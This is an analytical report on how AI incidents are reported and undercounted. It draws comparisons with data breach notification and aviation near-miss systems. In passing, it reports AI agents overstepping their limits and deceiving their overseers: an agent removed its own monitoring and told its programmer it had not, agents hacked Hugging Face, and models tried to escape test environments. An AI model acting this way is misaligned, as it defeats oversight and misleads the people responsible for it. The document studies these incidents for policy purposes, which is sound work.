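OpenAI's review has no comparable figure. Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow* quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of petabytes of agent activity logs. The review was still under way in September. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so nobody will read these logs line by line. The order in which OpenAI reviews them will also affect the count. If it looks for the most serious incidents first, later disclosures will tend to be more numerous and less serious, even if the agents' behaviour never changes.

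Old incidents can come to light only if records of them still exist. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the European Commission wants developers to document relevant information continuously, because early signs of a serious incident are often scattered and easily overwritten. A developer that kept few logs before July 2026 could search everything it had and honestly report finding no incidents.

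Meta's and Google's disclosures can't be compared with Anthropic's without knowing whether each company searched for incidents and how widely. As with data breaches, a company that searches thoroughly will seem worse than one that doesn't.

### Would the laws have caught these incidents?

The attack on Hugging Face probably met few of California's criteria for a reportable incident. Nobody has reported a death or injury from it, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. It could still have counted as deception of the developer. Although the attack took place during an evaluation, California excludes deception only in evaluations designed to provoke it, and this one was testing the agents' skill at hacking. OpenAI would have had to decide whether its agents had deceived it in order to undermine its controls, and whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

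The incident on 6 October seems closer to the definition. During ordinary coding work, not a test, an agent removed its own monitoring and then told the programmer that it had not. But a developer could argue that the episode didn't show an increased risk of catastrophe, and TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI was still trying to establish whether its models tended to evade monitoring or had merely followed instructions too zealously. The European duty is no clearer. The Hugging Face attack might qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach, but according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident covers only high-risk AI systems, not the separate duty on general-purpose models.

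Some incidents may fall under older laws. Business Today mentions an allegation that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. If the images contained personal data, European data protection law could require a report within 72 hours, whether or not the AI Act also requires one.

California may widen its definition. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the reporting duty could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hackings, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The recommendations, published two months later, propose expanding incident reporting, requiring independent safety testing and letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These were still proposals in November, and the legislature would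 have to pass any change to the law.

OpenAI has also asked for SB 53 to go further. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal, which would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would plainly cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not the October incidents, which involved no third party, or the messages on wikis.

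With a wider definition, the state would learn more, but the public might not. As long as the reports are exempt from records requests, the public would see only anonymised totals, if anything. In the American breach data, requiring organisations to notify an attorney general who did not publish the notices hardly changed the public count.

### The few rates that exist

A list of incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out all the times they didn't. A test counts those times too, so it can give a rate. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that AI models had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is about 4.5% to 14%.

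The institute chose the tasks and the environment, and the 122 runs are not a random sample of what AI agents do at work. A test can exaggerate the problem if it gives a model unusual opportunities or temptations, or understate it if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better. Multiplying 8.2% by the number of tasks a developer's agents perform in a year would therefore not give a reliable estimate of hidden incidents.

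Results from other tests vary widely. Business Today reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs and that Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly did so in 25%, but it does not give the number of runs. Anthropic's scan of 141,000 transcripts looked for cases in which a model reached someone else's system, a much higher threshold than an attempted escape, and found three incidents. This difference in threshold is one reason Anthropic's figure is thousands of times lower than the institute's.

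The same difference in definitions explains why the published totals differ so much. The table lists 19 incidents if the ten websites count as one and Meta, Google and the US government sites count as one each. It lists 28 if each website counts separately, though OpenAI's six cases may overlap with some of the others. Random Lengths News refers to "dozens" of recent incidents, and Business Today's headline refers to "tens of thousands" across companies, most of which are not public.

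The figure of tens of thousands can't serve as *N* in the formula for the public count without a stated definition of an incident and a count of how many meet it. Business Today says that some of the tens of thousands were deliberate attempts to make a model break its rules, which is how developers are supposed to find weaknesses. If 28 of 10,000 incidents were public, the hidden share would be 99.7%, but that share could include such tests.

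### What public incident databases add

Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database collects published reports that people submit to it, and the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gathers incidents from news coverage. According to Freshfields, the EU is trying to align its monitoring with the OECD's framework where it can. These databases are useful for finding cases and seeing what kinds of harm reach the press. They can also preserve accounts that a company might later revise or remove.

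The databases can show only a small fraction of the events inside developers. Even an incident that a developer had reported to California's Office of Emergency Services would not appear unless someone leaked the report. The databases resemble the early lists of data breaches that relied heavily on the media, but they have no published notification letters to draw on.

They can also mislead about timing. Six of the eleven incidents in the table became public in September 2026, but none is known to have occurred that month. A chart by date of publication would show a sudden jump in incidents that autumn, though part of the increase came from companies searching their records and reporters searching the web. Sorting by date of occurrence would be better, but half the dates are missing, and recent months would show too few incidents until later disclosures filled them in.

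It is also unclear what should count as one incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A database would normally list that attack as a single entry, the same as one agent leaving a comment on a teacher's website. Databases would be much more informative if they recorded severity and the dates of discovery and notice as well as publication, but only the developers can supply most of those dates.

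## Whether the cyber figures carry over to AI developers

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate a quantity in a new case. A city planning its first tram line, for example, might estimate the cost overrun from the overruns on other cities' tram lines. The hard part is choosing the class, because the tram line is also a large public project and a project run by that city, and each of those classes may have a different average overrun.

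When reporting is voluntary, privacy regulators probably miss 70% to 95% of the data breaches that meet a legal threshold. That range is a reasonable guess for AI incidents only if AI incidents share the features that kept breaches hidden or brought them to light.

### Six features that affect the hidden share

| Feature | Data breaches | Incidents at AI developers | AI hidden share compared with breaches |
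|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery by outsiders | Customers, banks and journalists can notice | Possible if an agent reaches someone else's system | Higher for internal incidents |
| Notice to affected people | Usually compulsory | No general duty | Higher |
| Definition | Fairly settled | Disputed | Uncertain |
| Detection | Often poor | Detailed logs, but too many to read | Uncertain |
| Number of firms | Many thousands | A handful | Uncertain |
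| Cost of disclosure | Notices, lawsuits, lost customers | Scrutiny, lost secrets, tighter regulation | Probably higher |

Stolen personal data tends to turn up where outsiders can notice it, such as in a fraudulent card payment. An AI agent that breaks into another company also leaves traces there, which is how Hugging Face detected the July attack. But nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed an agent removing its own monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. When a developer uses a model only internally, there are no customers to report incidents.

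Breach notification laws also require companies to tell the people affected, who can then make the incident public. The fraud at ChoicePoint became national news because 35,000 Californians received letters about it. The AI laws require developers to tell an authority, not the people affected. Breach notification laws still apply if an AI incident exposes personal data, but an agent can evade its developer's controls without exposing any.

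Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on what an AI incident is. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Counting only events that kill or injure someone would give few incidents, most of them hard to hide, while counting every blocked attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions could give thousands, nearly all of them hidden. The AIAAIC Repository, another database, defines an incident as an event that becomes public, so its hidden share is zero by definition. There is also no settled rule on whether the same failure in a hundred deployments is one incident or a hundred.

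Developers may be better at detection than most organisations that suffer data breaches. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers screen a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, send suspicious exchanges to slower but more thorough checks, and periodically review their logs. However, these systems produce more alerts than people can easily assess. Better detection can also either lower or raise the hidden share. If a developer detects 100 incidents instead of 50 but still discloses only five, the undisclosed share of detected incidents rises from 90% to 95%.

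There are so few AI developers that any average is unstable, because one firm can change it far more than a single retailer could change the national breach count. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Suppose each has the same number of incidents and discloses 10% of them. If one firm starts disclosing 90%, the industry's reporting rate rises from 10% to 23%, which is a count ratio of 2.3 with no change in the law.

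Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. An announcement may also reveal what an unreleased model can do or strengthen the case for regulating the whole industry, two risks that retailers rarely face. Still, developers volunteered several cases in 2026 that they could probably have kept quiet, so these drawbacks don't always deter disclosure.

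The breach range is probably too low for incidents that stay inside a developer, and it could be too high or too low for attacks on other organisations.

### Reports that reach only an authority

In the American breach data, notifying an attorney general who did not publish the notices had no detectable effect on the public count of breaches. California and New York have chosen a similar arrangement for AI incidents, with confidential reports, so the public count of AI incidents might hardly change even if every developer complied.

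The authority's own count can also be wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) fired three-quarters of air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981, then cited a fall in near-collision reports as evidence that flying was as safe as before. According to Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, a consumer group doubted this and used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions. Many had never been entered in the FAA's database. The FAA added a report only after its inspectors had investigated it, and it later found that some reports had not been investigated and others had never reached headquarters.

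The agency raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475, and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589. The original counts had left out 40% and 49% of the near collisions that pilots reported. Reported near collisions had been rising since the strike, not falling.

The consumer group could catch this error because it had a legal right to see the reports. California and New York exempt AI incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders could not check the anonymised yearly summaries in the same way. Someone with access to the reports, such as a legislative auditor, would have to do it. Arnold and Llerena also worry that reports will stay with a state agency that has little power to act on them. They want states to share the information with the federal government, and with the public where that is safe.

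### When the company judges the threshold

Compulsory reporting can still produce few reports when companies decide for themselves whether an incident meets the threshold. Under the SEC's rule, only 24 listed companies reported an incident in 2024.

Developers will have similar discretion in judging whether a model's deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, with the same definition as California and New York. They consider the requirement of materially increased risk the hardest one for the Hugging Face attack to meet. They also object that a developer must work out what an incident means before it has to report, when the report is supposed to help others work that out. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or show that safety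 measures have failed.

The industry wants narrow reporting duties instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that regulators would miss the serious ones. It recommends concrete thresholds for mandatory reporting, and voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs. The Forum's members would have to comply with any wider duty, so they have an interest in opposing one.

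The Dutch breach reports lend their concern some support, since many involved things like payment reminders sent to the wrong person. But volume is a much smaller problem with so few developers. If each of the Forum's six members filed a report every day, the total would be 2,190 a year, about 8% of what the Dutch regulator received in 2019. A report about an AI agent would take longer to assess than one about a misdirected letter, though, and a state office may have few people who can do it.

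The Frontier Model Forum also warns that vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently. The deception test seems open to this criticism because it is hard to apply, and to Arnold and Llerena's because it covers few incidents.

### Seven disclosed incidents

Readers can learn little from a short list of disclosures. Suppose, for illustration, that AI developers voluntarily disclose seven incidents in a year. If incidents come to light independently and at a steady average rate, the yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval for its average is about 2.8 to 14.4. Seven or more disclosures would occur in only 2.5% of years if the average were 2.8, and seven or fewer would be equally rare if it were 14.4.

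An analyst could estimate how many incidents a compulsory regime would reveal by multiplying the existing count by a ratio from the cyber evidence. A low ratio would be 1.6, the bottom of the interval for the strictest American breach laws compared with the weakest. A high ratio would be 8, close to the largest Australian ratio.

| Count ratio | Average of 2.8 a year | Seven a year | Average of 14.4 a year |
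|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.5 | 11 | 23 |
| 8 | 23 | 56 | 115 |

The result is anywhere from about 4 to 115 incidents a year. The range estimates a long-run average, so it can start below seven, because the seven disclosures could have come from an unusually bad year. This is not a 95% interval, since nobody knows how likely it is that the ratio for AI incidents lies between 1.6 and 8. The American ratio compares public counts, while the Australian one compares reports to a regulator, and neither includes incidents that a compulsory regime would miss.

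Even this range is too narrow, because AI incidents are not independent. Several can come from one model or one badly configured test. Suppose the seven incidents had only three separate causes. The Poisson interval for three is 0.6 to 8.8. At an average of 7/3 incidents per cause, that becomes 1.4 to 20.5 incidents, and applying the two count ratios widens it to between 2 and 164. This calculation assumes that every cause produces the same number of incidents, and the range is wider still if the numbers vary.

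Researchers who study data breaches account for clustering with a negative binomial model, but they have hundreds of counts to estimate how strong the clustering is. One year with seven incidents is too little data to estimate it.

Disclosures also come in bursts, as they did when developers and journalists searched for incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. Seven disclosures that all followed one search reflect that search more than the yearly rate. In a year when nobody looks, the count might be zero. The Poisson upper limit for zero is 3.7, so multiplying by even the ratio of 8 would give an estimate of at most 30 incidents, however many the logs contained.

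### Aviation as another reference class

Aviation is another possible comparison, because many of the AI incidents of 2026 were closer to near misses than to data breaches. The industry has collected reports of near misses for decades, mostly by protecting the people who report them.

The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1970) describes a policy, in force since 1968, that gave immunity from penalties to pilots and controllers who reported near collisions. The agency ended the policy on 31 December 1971, according to its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972).

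Interest in a wider reporting system grew after an airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing 92 people. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the FAA set up a reporting programme the next year but got little response. Many aviation groups distrusted the agency, partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. So in 1976 the FAA brought in NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports.

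NASA first checked each report for crimes and accidents, and passed any it found to the authorities with the reporter's name. An analyst could phone the reporter for more detail. The analyst then removed anything that might identify the reporter, within 72 hours if possible. NASA destroyed the original after 45 days. If someone reported an incident in time, the FAA waived penalties for everyone involved. The FAA could still act in cases of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct if it had evidence from another source.

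Supporters called the immunity "an absolutely critical incentive". By 1979, the head of the FAA wanted to end it because he thought it interfered with enforcement, and he compromised only after an outcry. In an evaluation that year, aviation groups said the system had brought significant safety benefits, while the FAA's responses were largely negative. Eisenbraun's account favours the groups, but they represented people who benefited from the immunity. NASA's involvement was also new, so the history doesn't show how much the immunity contributed by itself.

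A later American programme suggests the same conclusion. Rosenkrans (2012) reports in *Voluntary Revelations* that air traffic controllers filed far more reports, and more candid ones, under a voluntary scheme than they had before.

The clearest figures come from Denmark. Christensen (2007), a director of the Danish aviation authority, says in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that a freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal the contents of its safety reports in 1997. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996. Dekker and Laursen likewise write that reporting to confidential systems falls sharply or stops when contributors face exposure, for example through court proceedings.

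In August 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory in civil aviation. The same law barred the aviation authority from disclosing the reports and protected people from prosecution based on what they had reported. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002. About 870 of them concerned air traffic control, and many of these were of a kind it had not received before. The increase lasted, with the total staying at around 3,700 a year until 2007.

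A 75% rise is a count ratio of 1.75, which implies a hidden share of at least 43%. That ratio is well below the 4.5 to 8.5 for privacy regulators. But the rise may partly have been a recovery from the loss of trust in 1997. If pilots were still reporting at the 1998 rate just before the new law, a 75% increase would have returned reports to only about 88% of the 1996 level. And because the duty, the confidentiality and the immunity all began together, the figures can't show which mattered most.

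For AI developers, the Danish case suggests that publishing incident reports can discourage people from filing them, an effect that the American breach data don't show. Publishing breach notices raised the public count of breaches, but exposing pilots' reports reduced the number that the authority received. A rule that makes every AI incident report public could therefore give the public more information about some incidents while leaving the government with less information about others. As a compromise, Denmark kept the reports secret and published an anonymised yearly analysis.

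Denmark's aviation reporting system might not work as well for AI. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders, so removing a pilot's name was often enough to hide who had reported. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so the description of an incident could easily identify the company. Aviation immunity also protects individuals who admit to mistakes, whereas an AI law would protect large companies, which may need less encouragement and more deterrence. A better parallel to the pilot may be an engineer at an AI developer who notices a problem and fears losing their job.

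Near-miss counts are also a poor measure of danger. The FAA set no minimum distance for a near collision and counted one whenever a pilot believed it had happened. Moore notes that pilots reported 758 in 1985, the most in several years, yet that year had the second-lowest number of actual midair collisions in two decades. *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, adds that only reported incidents are known. Reports of AI near misses could help developers find hazards, but a rise in their number would not show that AI had become more dangerous.

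### When lawyers discourage written records

A duty to report is less useful if a company avoids writing down what went wrong. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people who deal with cyber incidents, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. US courts generally can't force a company to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. After an attack, companies therefore often have a lawyer hire and supervise the investigators, hoping these protections will cover the findings.

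Court rulings in cases involving Capital One and Rutter's left lawyers less confident that this would work, and many now prefer to have no report at all. Of the 23 lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed, none always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because it "would have to document all the screw ups". Lawyers also often refused to give written material to insurers, regulators or the police.

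Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They found many of their subjects through insurers' lists of approved law firms, and lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to oppose written reports. The figure of about half may therefore be too high for lawyers in general. The pattern is still plausible because investigators independently said final reports had become rarer.

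Not everyone agrees that the rules on privilege are to blame. In the Capital One case, the court dismissed concerns that its approach would discourage companies from investigating properly. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024), writing for legal practitioners, blame growing pressure from lawsuits and regulators, which they say is straining the privilege and exposing victims of cyberattacks to more risk. Their main example is the SEC's attempt to get information from Covington & Burling, a law firm that had been hacked. On this view, weakening the privilege would make victims even more cautious.

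As a compromise, Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigation records confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, but requiring companies to disclose specified forensic evidence. This would remove the reason to route everything through lawyers without letting companies hide the facts. The federal law on critical infrastructure already includes a small part of this idea, since a company doesn't give up its privilege by filing a report.

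AI developers have somewhat less control over the raw evidence, because their systems automatically record what an agent does. A lawyer can discourage an engineer from writing an analysis, but the transcript exists unless the company deletes it. The analysis still matters, because Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face attack that would be hard to answer from a log alone, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and whether OpenAI had seen warning signs before. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so a developer could comply without answering any of these questions.

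### The argument over cyber reporting as a model

Proposals to borrow from cybersecurity are older than the current AI laws. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) urged developers to share more information about incidents, and said the practice was more mature in the nuclear and cybersecurity industries. It expected that early experience with sharing could guide later laws. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub, modelled on existing reporting systems, where developers and whistleblowers could send reports. They argued that someone who discovered a dangerous capability had no obvious place to report it.

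*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for compulsory reporting, partly because the United States already requires it in other sectors that matter for national security. This argument from consistency doesn't depend on the cyber rules having worked well. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) makes a different argument, based on 48 AI incidents to which the companies involved or others had responded. Such responses can add details that press reports lack, much as disclosures by affected companies do in cybersecurity.

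Critics of the comparison mostly accept that developers should share information, but think other industries offer a better design. *Beyond Training* (2026) favours the aviation model, in which airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations. It warns that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The FAA's near-collision figures support the point about regulators, because the agency ran the system and also used its own incomplete count to defend its record. Cyber reporting rarely separates these roles. A company usually investigates itself, or hires the investigator, and reports to an authority that may fine it.

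The Frontier Model Forum also draws on cybersecurity, but mainly on the field's voluntary sharing of threat information. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. It says the agreement's first year led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no figures. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how the agreement worked unclear. Because members share mainly with one another, the agreement adds nothing to the public count of incidents.

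The Danish reports support the Forum's claim that fear of exposure discourages reporting. But Denmark got its increase by combining protection with a legal duty to report, so its experience doesn't justify relying on voluntary channels. Reports to privacy regulators also rose several times over once they became compulsory.

Deadlines are another point of disagreement. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require AI incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. European organisations also have 72 hours to report a data breach. The Forum objects to short deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause. Arnold and Llerena would allow a brief notice first and a full report once the company has dealt with the incident. European data protection law works much like this, and it probably encourages some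 organisations to report incidents that turn out not to matter. Such reports would be a fairly small burden in AI because there are so few developers.
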